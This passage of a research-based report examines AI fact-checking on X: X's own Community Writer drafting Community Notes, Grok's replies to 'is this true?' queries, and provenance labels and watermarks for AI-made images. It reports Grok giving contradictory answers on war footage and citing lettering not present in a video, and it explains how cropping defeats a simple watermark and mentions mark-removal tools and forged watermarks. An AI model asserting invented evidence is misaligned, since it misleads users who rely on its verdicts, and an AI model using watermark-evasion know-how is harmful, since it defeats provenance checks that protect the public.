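The XXL feed is much faster, but a writer that uses it has to find a few worthwhile posts among thousands. X discourages guessing by tying the number of notes a writer may submit each day to its hit rate:

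hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all notes

Suppose that of an AI writer's last 100 notes, raters found 20 helpful and 4 not helpful, and 76 are still undecided. The writer's hit rate is (20 − 4) / 100, or 16%. For hit rates between 15% and 20%, the daily limit on notes is 200 + 6,000 × (hit rate − 0.15), so this writer's limit is 260. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500.

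The limit cannot exceed five times the writer's recent daily average, so a writer averaging 30 notes a day gets 150 instead of 260. X also calculates a 14-day rate that excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, and uses whichever rate is higher. If the writer had produced all 100 notes in the past two weeks and 30 of them were excluded, its rate would be 16 / 70, or 23%. If raters find three of the last five decided notes not helpful, the limit drops to five a day regardless of these calculations.

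### One post through the Community Writer

X's own engineers built the largest of these AI writers, the Community Writer, and describe it in a paper by Miller and colleagues. Suppose someone posts a nine-year-old photograph of a flooded airport and says it was taken this morning. A user asks Grok about it, and the post enters the XXL feed.

The Community Writer first estimates whether a post is likely to get a helpful note, based on the post's wording, views and reposts, and its author's history. In June 2026, 17% of posts in the XXL feed passed this stage. The program handles the newest posts in each queue first, so a backlog does not delay its response to a new rumour.

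Two versions of Grok then research the photograph on the web and on X. One is the standard Grok 4.20 with detailed instructions. The other is CN Grok, which X trained further on notes that people had found helpful. Each version either declines to write a note or writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.

Next, the drafts go through several filters. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. Another compares it with the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. A third examines screenshots of the post and of the pages the note cites. If the note says the photograph is old, a cited page must show the same photograph. An article that only describes a flood at that airport is not enough.

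After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute. Once the note has three ratings, the program uses them, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, to estimate whether the note will succeed, and deletes it if success looks unlikely. Deleted notes still count against the quota. If a note is neither deleted nor visible, the program may propose a revised one after one hour and again after three.

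In June, 682,889 posts entered the XXL feed. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and 946 received a helpful note from it, or about one in 720 of all posts in the feed.

Miller and colleagues measured the Community Writer's results from 2 to 29 June, while its software was kept unchanged. It proposed 41% of all notes on X and wrote 52% of those rated helpful, and its notes received 22% of the ratings. It was ahead of every other writer on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed a note. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones.

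The researchers interpret the 42% as people seeing an AI note, finding it good and deciding not to write another. It could also include posts that no human writer looked at, and posts where a volunteer would have written a note if the AI had not written one first.

They also describe AI notes as additional to human ones, because the number of helpful notes a day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026. But DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that accounts running the Community Writer wrote 55% of September's helpful notes. Everyone else therefore wrote about 84 helpful notes for every 100 that people had written a year earlier (45% of 186). On this rough calculation, the number of helpful notes written by people fell by at least 16%. Some writers may have found that AI had already covered the posts they would have written about, and others may have left. The news site Indicator has also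 reported an 8.4% fall in the number of contributors who write at least one note a month.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI note writer, which used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings in total, from 42,521 raters. The table gives the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

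| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better with all three groups. The gap is much smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI note did better in 15.8%, and the human note did better in 13.2%. About half of the posts had no human note, so the table partly compares notes on different posts.

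Yet X showed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones, partly because the AI notes tended to come later. AI writers received a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note whenever they noticed the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and human notes had a median of 51 ratings while AI notes had 22. Under the formula above, a note with an average support of 0.5 scores 0.43 with 51 ratings and 0.35 with 22, so X would show it with 51 ratings but not with 22.

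When Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison covered only 12% of the AI notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the shares were 27.9% for AI and 27.0% for humans. Timing therefore seems to explain most of the AI notes' disadvantage, but without that disadvantage they are about level with human notes, not clearly ahead. By June 2026 the Community Writer, the largest AI writer, was usually first, so timing now favours it.

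*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of 24 AI writers by the American think tank R Street, found that X showed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human notes. This seems to contradict the results above, but Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer because both kinds of note were about the same set of posts. R Street compared notes by AI writers, who chose from posts that users had already questioned, with all human notes on X, including many about cryptocurrency scams and nearly a fifth that classified the post as not misleading.

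Raters in Li and Bakker's study praised AI notes more often than human ones for good sources and neutral language, but they also said more often that an AI note wasn't needed. On posts with both kinds of note, raters gave this reason in 36.6% of the less favourable ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those of human notes. For AI notes, this was often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim.

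The AI's advantage was clearest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content. The AI could look at pictures and search the web, but it had no tool for detecting AI-made images, and a newly generated picture has no original for a search to find. This weakness may affect many notes, since R Street found that AI writers marked 39.4% of the posts they wrote about as containing manipulated media, while people marked 13.3% of theirs.

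### What the ratings protect against

Raters judge a note's helpfulness, which can differ from its accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes predate AI writers and concern a subject with good official sources. Their own evaluation measures ratings, views and outcomes but not factual errors. In Li and Bakker's experiment, critical raters marked AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%), which suggests similar accuracy if the raters were right.

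The system can also withhold accurate notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives the example of a false claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The claim began with screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its vote totals, and X's owner, Elon Musk, helped spread it. The news agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none received enough agreement to appear. The Community Writer may make such missing notes harder to notice, because software that learns which notes raters agree on will probably discard a correction that would divide them.

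Organised groups can also get notes removed. Columbia Journalism Review describes a post claiming that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. A note refuting it became visible after about three hours. The account behind the post then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note disappeared within about a day.

X's rules for raters may add pressure to conform. Since September 2022, contributors have gained or lost standing according to whether their ratings match the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint scale fell after the change, from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that controversial subjects attracted relatively fewer notes. X also began showing notes on its main site in November 2022, which may have changed who took part. But established raters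 shifted more than newcomers, as one would expect if the rule had changed their behaviour.

X says that users decide which notes appear, not the company or an AI, and that agreement between people who normally disagree protects against one-sided notes. X also publishes the algorithm and its data so that outsiders can check the results. These protections work better against biased notes than against missing ones.

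Volunteers' time is also scarce. About 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, a share that has barely changed in three years, according to DiResta. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that met X's other main requirements and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings from established contributors after their first day.

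Miller and colleagues say the Community Writer filters its drafts and deletes weak notes early because raters' attention is limited. R Street's figures support the claim that AI notes use less of that attention, with 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for each human note. Deleting notes after three or four ratings must also remove some that would have succeeded. Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers may stay longer if more of the notes they rate appear, but they do not test this.

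Changing the publication rule could get more notes shown, and sooner, without more ratings. Laprevotte proposes showing a note when its support is at least as strong and as broad as that of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945 visible notes, which a sample of raters graded about as highly as those that only X's rule published. Notes that both rules accept would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier.

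X's ownership of the largest AI note writer became widely known only in autumn 2026. In May, Indicator had reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, and had described them as the work of a small group of hobbyists and researchers. Miller and colleagues' paper later showed that X ran most of the leading accounts. In September, DiResta counted six of these accounts and found that they wrote more than 90% of all AI notes.

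Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers, faces the same entry tests and quotas, and is open-source software that anyone can run. Human raters still decide which notes are shown, and human writers can add a note to any post. But raters can choose only among proposed notes, so the company that writes most of them strongly influences which posts receive a correction and what it says.

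Even under equal rules, outsiders also face higher costs than X. The Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes in June, of which about 3,600 became visible. DiResta points out that X can run its own models and search its own posts without paying, while an outsider must pay for both. Some state and local government websites also block automated visitors, including DiResta's election bot. When an election official explains an incident on Facebook or X, the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker reports the explanation elsewhere.

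## Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, a user who doubts a post can reply to it with "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, usually answers under the question within minutes. No one checks Grok's answers before they appear, whereas a Community Note needs the approval of volunteers with different viewpoints before the public sees it.

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 and opened it to non-paying users in December 2024, according to the German broadcaster DW. Since March 2025, X users have been able to bring it into public conversations by tagging it. Over the next six months, "is this true?" was the most common message people sent to the bot, Indicator reported.

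### From the tag to the reply

Suppose the nine-year-old photograph of a flooded airport circulates again, and someone tags Grok under it. The model receives the question and the post. It can search the web and recent posts on X, and then writes a short answer, which its account posts as a reply. Searching X helps with events too new for news sites to have covered, but it also adds unreliable posts to the evidence. If hundreds of accounts have shared the photograph as new, their posts may seem to confirm that it is.

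SpaceXAI, as xAI now calls itself, publishes the bot's standing instructions. In 2025 these told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. In practice it still relies on mainstream sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged, as Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

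Grok usually answers quickly, but it leaves many questions unanswered. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a median wait of 2.68 minutes across 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. By early 2026 the median was 59 seconds, according to Wack and Warren. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok replied to only about 62% of tags in autumn 2025, when non-paying users had tighter limits than subscribers.

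Few people besides the person who asked see Grok's reply. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views. Mei and colleagues found that half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. A single wrong answer therefore misleads few people directly, but a correct one also reaches few of the thousands who saw the original post.

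Users can get an answer from Grok without leaving X, which the Indian fact-checking site Alt News sees as an advantage over ChatGPT. Someone who tags Grok leaves the lateral reading to the bot and cannot see how well the bot did it unless the reply names its sources.

### Who asks, and what Grok's name does to the answer

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tried to count every English-language fact-check request that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. Perplexity is an AI search company whose bot also replies when users tag it on X. The total has changed as the researchers revised their paper. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million in January 2026, and the February version gave 1,671,841. According to Wack and Warren, the latest version, from September 2026, gives 1,555,275.

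In the February version, these requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. For Grok alone, Bobek and colleagues found a share of 17.8% in their sample, and Mei and colleagues found 21.7% in theirs. Both teams used a language model to sort exchanges in many languages by purpose, and Mei's team let one exchange count under several purposes, so differences in definition probably explain much of the gap.

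The February version also compares users by party. Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity, according to a summary by Rand, a professor at Cornell University. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots, including Musk's, rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones.

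Renault and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI fact-check moved people's beliefs toward its verdict about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that an answer came from Grok, but not when told it came from Perplexity. Rand sees an early sign that people with different politics are coming to trust different AI fact-checkers, as they do with other media.

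A slant in the answers themselves seems to matter less. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent ...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that the researchers had deliberately slanted. One searched only left-leaning outlets, such as *Mother Jones*, the other searched only right-leaning ones, such as Breitbart, and each wrote from that side's point of view.

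People came to trust false headlines less and true headlines more whichever chatbot they used. The chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines far from the reader's views. Trust in those headlines rose less when the chatbot's politics were also opposed to the reader's. This suggests that the party split over Grok comes largely from its name and owner, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

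### What else a questioned post receives

Most posts that people ask Grok about have no Community Note. Bobek and colleagues found that 4.9% of the 69,157 posts in their sample had a note. Even among posts that users had asked Grok to verify, about 10% had a note and 2.2% had a publicly visible one.

Wack and Warren found much the same a year later. They took a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with one of four English phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". The sample contained 47,899 queries, which implies about 8,000 a day on X for those phrases alone. They then excluded deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, because notes rarely appear on replies. Of the remaining 29,294 posts, 15.6% had received a note by October and 3.3% carried a visible one, or about one for every thirty answers from Grok.

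Grok was also faster. On posts that got a visible note, the note appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first sampled question to Grok.

Researchers disagree about whether Grok draws people away from Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note, and concluded that the two systems run in parallel. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used earlier participation in Community Notes to project later participation, then compared the projection with actual participation after Grok arrived. Over three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection, Indicator reports. Both findings could be right, because comparing posts would not detect volunteers who had stopped writing notes altogether. But other changes on X in the same months could also explain the shortfall.

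Grok's answers are harder to check than Community Notes. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. AI writers of Community Notes must include working links in nearly all their test notes.

### Doubts about true posts

Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and judged 51.4% of those true. It gave mixed answers on another fifth of the posts it answered about and declined to judge 2%. If its verdicts are roughly right, people who question a post are about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as a false one.

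The finding depends on Grok's accuracy, so the researchers had Perplexity's model judge 600 of the queried posts independently. Among the claims it could resolve, Perplexity's model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the overall share of "true" verdicts, counting each query separately. Counting this way lowered Grok's share of "true" verdicts to 46.9%, because false posts attracted more questions.

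corrected share = 0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × (1 − 0.798) = 0.395 + 0.107 = 0.502

The first term is the "true" verdicts that Perplexity confirmed, and the second is the "false" verdicts it overturned. Nearly one verdict in five looks wrong by this test, but the mistakes in the two directions almost cancel out, so the estimate that half of the questioned posts are true is much more reliable than any single answer. The test would miss errors that both models make.

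Some people who type "is this true?" do not doubt the post. A language model classed 24.4% of the queries as jokes, taunts or not real questions. Excluding them raised the share of true posts only slightly, to 53.2%. Users also bring in Grok to win arguments. Mei and colleagues found that Grok acted as an advocate for one side in 19.4% of exchanges and settled a disputed fact in 11.2%.

Someone who wrongly doubts a true post gets little help from other systems. Across 39 fact-checking organisations, 8% of published verdicts were "true", and the median share among organisations with at least 500 checks was 1.1%. But at Wisconsin Watch, an American newsroom that answers questions from its readers, the share was 73.7%, which suggests that the claims the public asks about are often true.

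X does not publicly display Community Notes that confirm a post is accurate. Contributors can write a note classifying a post as "not misleading", and other users can rate it. But a note needs "helpful" status to become visible, and Wack and Warren found in the published code that the rules for assigning this status skip all "not misleading" notes. X stopped assigning any status to these notes in March 2022, explaining that raters often thought the post didn't need a note. Later that year it began assigning them statuses again, but only ones that keep them hidden. According to its documentation, X plans to allow "helpful" status for them in future.

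Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading. The table shows the notes on posts that Grok judged true or false.

| | Posts Grok judged true | Posts Grok judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 9,785 | 9,257 |
| Received a note calling the post misleading | 10.0% | 25.4% |
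| Received a note confirming the post | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Received a note of either kind | 10.4% | 25.7% |
| Carried a visible note | 1.6% | 7.0% |

Of the posts that Grok judged true, 10.0% received a critical note, 5.0% received a confirming note, and 10.4% received at least one of the two. About 4.6% therefore received both, so roughly nine in ten posts with a confirming note also had a critical one. Volunteers seem to write confirming notes mainly to oppose a correction that someone else has proposed, not to reassure readers. If X changed its rule and volunteers went on as before, at most 5% of these posts could carry a confirmation.

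Among the posts that Grok judged true, 152 carried visible notes calling them misleading, 171 notes in total. More than half of these notes said the central claim was false, so either the note or Grok was wrong. In another 37.4%, the note writers accepted the claim but objected to its framing, missing context or a detail. A reader who sees a note may assume the whole post is false when only a detail is wrong.

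### Contradictory answers about war footage

In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, an X user posted an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport and claimed it showed Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv. The video got over 6.8 million views. The user insisted that it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by DFRLab, an American group that investigates online disinformation, found that users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and that it replied 312 times.

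Grok's replies contradicted one another, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, and others said it was damaged, in some cases blaming a Houthi missile that had struck there in May. Some placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran and cited lettering that was not in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

Before a Community Note appeared, Grok said in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. If the replies were independent, two people who asked had a 43% chance of getting different answers on that point (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). Neither would have known that the answers differed unless they read the other's reply.

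A screenshot shows the Community Note under the post at 2:39 pm, and Grok's replies began citing it a minute later. The note was used as evidence that the video was fake in 67 replies, although a few still called the video real. Grok was relying on an answer that volunteers had written, and had not become better at examining the video.

In several replies, Grok said that a second AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, was real, and cited reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were right that Iran had struck Israel, but that did not make the video real. Grok did better with a written rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. It declined to confirm the rumour in all of the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined.

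Grok has also misidentified real images. During the Los Angeles protests that month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of National Guard soldiers sleeping on floors. Grok's replies to users placed the pictures in Afghanistan in 2021, but PolitiFact found that they were genuine. Users asked about the pictures in about two-thirds of the 434 replies that tagged Grok under the post, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*. Full Fact reported that Grok also misidentified a video shared by London's police, which showed the crowd at a "Unite the Kingdom" rally, as footage of an anti-lockdown protest in 2020.

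These mistakes continued during the war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. When Full Fact tested Grok 4 directly, rather than through tags on X, Grok presented a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. It also treated fake pictures of an Iranian children's funeral and a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real, and it repeated the mistake about the human chain after Full Fact had published its article.

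But Grok also helped to defend real footage. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than a hundred children. Posts soon claimed that videos from the school showed earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings to people who asked about the videos.

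ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts Grok's references to Factnameh, which ASL19 runs. They rose from three on the day before the war to 214 on its second day, and reached 560, in 17 languages, by the ceasefire on 8 April. The count covers only replies that named Factnameh, so it does not measure how often Grok was wrong about the war when it cited another source or none.

### How often the answers are right

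Grok's answers do much better on average across all subjects than these cases suggest. Renault and colleagues hired professional fact-checkers to rate posts that the bots had also judged, and compared how often they agreed.

| Version of the paper | Posts rated | Grok agreed with a fact-checker | Fact-checkers agreed with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 (latest) | 188 | 57.9% | 59.3% |

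In the latest version of the study, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another. With three labels (true, false and uncertain), random guessing would agree a third of the time. The February version showed a clear gap, but both samples are small enough for the results to shift by several points. The September figure is for Grok 3, a model from early 2025. In the February comparison, the researchers also used the newer Grok 4 through its API, and it agreed with the fact-checkers 64% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other, according to Rand.

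Grok and Perplexity sometimes contradict Community Notes. According to Glauser, the first version of the paper reported that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that notes had called misleading. Raters with different viewpoints had agreed on those notes, so many of the posts were probably not borderline cases. The bots also contradict each other. In the February version, they gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had judged, and for 13.6%, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false.

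The average also gives little indication of how accurate Grok is on war footage. In Wack and Warren's sample, users asked whether an image or video was genuine in about 5% of the answered queries and whether a statement was true in 90%, so Grok could misjudge every image and video and lose only about five points of overall accuracy. Images and videos matter far more in a war, and reliable reports about them often come hours after the first questions.

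Mantzarlis advises against relying on Grok for a single answer about breaking news or conflict images. He cites its false answers about US strikes on Iran and the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, and notes that even X's head of product has publicly corrected it. He also says research suggests its verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall and improve over time.

Many of Grok's answers taken together are more useful than one. Mantzarlis and his colleagues at Indicator built a public tracker that lists the posts people most often ask Grok to check and gives its median verdict on each. Under the airport video, most replies did not confirm the claim even before the note appeared, so the median would probably have been right, but nearly a third of the people who asked got the wrong answer.

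Newer models may narrow this gap, but Grok will still need written evidence that it can find. Fact-checkers that block the programs AI companies use to collect web pages may keep their own corrections out of Grok's answers. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block these programs, and 22.6% did not know whether they do.

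## Labels on AI-made images and video

Grok judged the airport video by how it looked and what other people had written about it. The company whose software makes such a video can remove much of the guesswork by marking the file, so that a platform can recognise the mark and show a label such as "AI-generated". The label describes how the image or video was made, not whether its caption is true, and readers often confuse the two.

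### One picture on its way to a feed

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that images made with ChatGPT would carry two marks. One is provenance data, a signed record of which tool made the image and when. The other is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but software can read.

If the man posts the original file on LinkedIn, which looks for provenance data, the platform can label the picture automatically. If he posts a screenshot instead, the new file won't contain that data. The watermark will probably survive, because a screenshot copies the pixels, but cropping and compression can weaken it. He adds the caption "Bridge down this morning, ten cars in the river". A neighbour saves the picture and sends it to a group chat, and someone there posts it on another platform. Any label LinkedIn added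 is lost, because it was part of LinkedIn's page, not the file.

The man could also label the picture himself. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require users to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead. But someone who wants people to believe the bridge collapsed will not do this. He also doesn't have to use ChatGPT. Many image generators add no marks and have little incentive to start, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

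### Signed provenance data

Most companies that attach provenance data follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Users see the data under the name Content Credentials. For the bridge picture, the process works like this:

1. ChatGPT's software writes statements about the file, called assertions. Guidance from C2PA requires at least one to state whether the software created the file from scratch or opened an existing one for editing. Another field can record that the source was a generative AI model.
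2. The software calculates a hash of the image and of each assertion. A hash is a short string of characters computed from data, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different one.
3. It collects the hashes in one record and signs it with a secret key that only OpenAI holds. The signed package, called a manifest, goes into the image file.
4. A program that opens the file later recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with OpenAI's public key. If anyone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails.
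5. The program then looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, because anyone can create a key and sign a false record with it.

A successful check is strong evidence that OpenAI's software made the image and that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't show whether the caption is accurate. For example, a real photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid credentials when someone posts it with a caption saying the flood happened this morning.

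Platforms also lose detail when they turn the record into a label. The data can distinguish an AI-generated picture from a retouched photograph, but a three-word label may not. Meta's first label read "Made with AI". According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the company hurriedly changed it to "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images.

A missing manifest proves almost nothing about a file's origin. The camera or AI generator that made the file may not write manifests, or the file may be a screenshot of a ChatGPT image, which doesn't keep the original's manifest. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, warns developers not to read "not detected" as proof that a person made the content.

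### Watermarks in the pixels

A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. In one old, simple method, the software adds a secret pattern of random +1s and −1s to the brightness of the pixels, which runs from 0 to 255. A change of one step is too small to notice. To check a picture, the software multiplies each pixel's brightness by the same pattern's value at that spot and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative values cancel out, so the average is close to 0. In a marked picture, the added pattern is multiplied by itself, which adds 1 at every pixel, so the average is close to 1.

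Chance also moves the average a little, by about 50 / √1,000,000, or 0.05, if brightness typically varies by 50 steps across a picture of a million pixels. A result near 1 is therefore far too high to be an accident. With a cut-off of 0.155, the software would wrongly flag only about one unmarked picture in 1,000. But if someone trims ten pixels from the left edge, every remaining pixel is compared with the wrong value in the pattern, and the average falls to about 0 although most of the watermark is still in the picture.

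Google's SynthID, the most widely used watermark for AI images, uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that adds the mark to a finished image and a decoder that looks for it, so the same system works with any generator. A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see, and a mark that also carries a message, such as which model made the picture, is harder to hide and to recover. Google tested a version of SynthID that it offers to partners against other methods, with each set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake. Google's version did best on both picture quality and how well the mark survived editing.

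Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025 and over 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tarre (2026) in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. Anyone can now upload a file to the SynthID Detector or ask Gemini about it. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* reports that the detector also recognises content from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

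Meta uses a different watermark, called Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance has its own detector. Someone who receives the bridge picture without knowing where it came from may therefore have to try several websites. Even if none of them finds a mark, the picture could still come from an AI generator that doesn't add one. EBU Spotlight's summer survey of these tools (2026) found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. The survey also mentions tools that, according to their makers, remove SynthID marks.

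Cropping is a common edit, and it may stop Meta's detector from recognising AI-made images. Reuters tested 40 images from Meta's new generator in July 2026. Meta's detector recognised all 40 originals but only 45% of them after cropping, according to AI or Not, a company with a competing detector. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one, but it can mislead too. Google watermarks pictures edited with its AI as well as those its AI generates. A journalist's genuine photograph of an air strike could therefore test positive after someone used Gemini to brighten it, and someone could do this on purpose to discredit the photograph. Gowal and colleagues also list forged watermarks among the attacks they have to defend against, and say that perfect security is impossible.

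### Detectors that guess from the content

Some detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave behind, rather than for a mark. Engineers train them on large numbers of real and AI-made pictures. Nvidia's detector for newsrooms, for example, scores each frame of a video and then gives an overall probability that the video is synthetic. In principle, such tools can catch pictures from companies that don't mark their output. In practice, they often fail on pictures from new generators and on compressed or edited files.

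*WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) is the test closest to fact-checkers' work. It contains 600 AI-generated or edited images that people had used to support claims about public events, collected from news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People checked the evidence for each image. All ten specialised detectors had lower balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on fake and real pictures) than they had averaged on eight older tests. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors answered "real", so taking a vote among several detectors would not have helped with those images.

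Small changes to real photographs were especially hard to detect. Most detectors correctly accepted an original photograph but also accepted a version with one part altered. Most specialised detectors caught more fakes when the picture was cropped out of the surrounding post. General models of the kind behind chatbots mostly caught fewer after cropping, perhaps because they had been using the text of the post as a clue.

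Detectors also flag genuine photographs as AI-made. *Déjà VAE* (2026) measured how often this happens with degraded photographs, because journalists and moderators use these tools and a false alarm can harm a real person. It found that a widely used test overstates how well detectors work on pictures from the internet. Genuine pictures in group chats have usually been compressed several times, so the people most likely to need a detector are often checking degraded files. Where most pictures are genuine, even a modest false-alarm rate would mean that most flagged pictures are genuine too, as with the flagged posts in the feed of 1,000.

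### How often platforms add the labels they promised

Recognising an AI-made file that carries a mark should be much easier than guessing whether an unmarked one was made by AI. In October 2025 Indicator published an audit of five platforms that had promised to label AI content. Over three weeks its journalists posted 516 AI-made images and videos, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve.

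Labeling improved, except on Instagram. For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Whether a file got a label depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload it. One cause is that companies don't all record a file's AI origin in the same place. Meta AI marks its images as AI-made in a metadata field defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and IPTC concludes that the three don't examine that field. OpenAI and Google put the information in C2PA data. Andy Parsons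 of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read this data but sometimes use it only internally and show users nothing.

The makers of generators have not done much better with their public detectors. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked at 13 large providers that new laws appeared to cover. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator. All these audits used content from known tools, and the March audit used only content from companies that had promised to mark it. Fakes by people who avoid such tools will therefore get labels less often than the table suggests.

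### What the wording of a label changes

When a label does appear, it makes people somewhat less likely to believe the post. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed. The post had either no label or one of several versions of a label. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim. The table gives the change in belief compared with no label, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

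| Label | Experiment | Change in belief |
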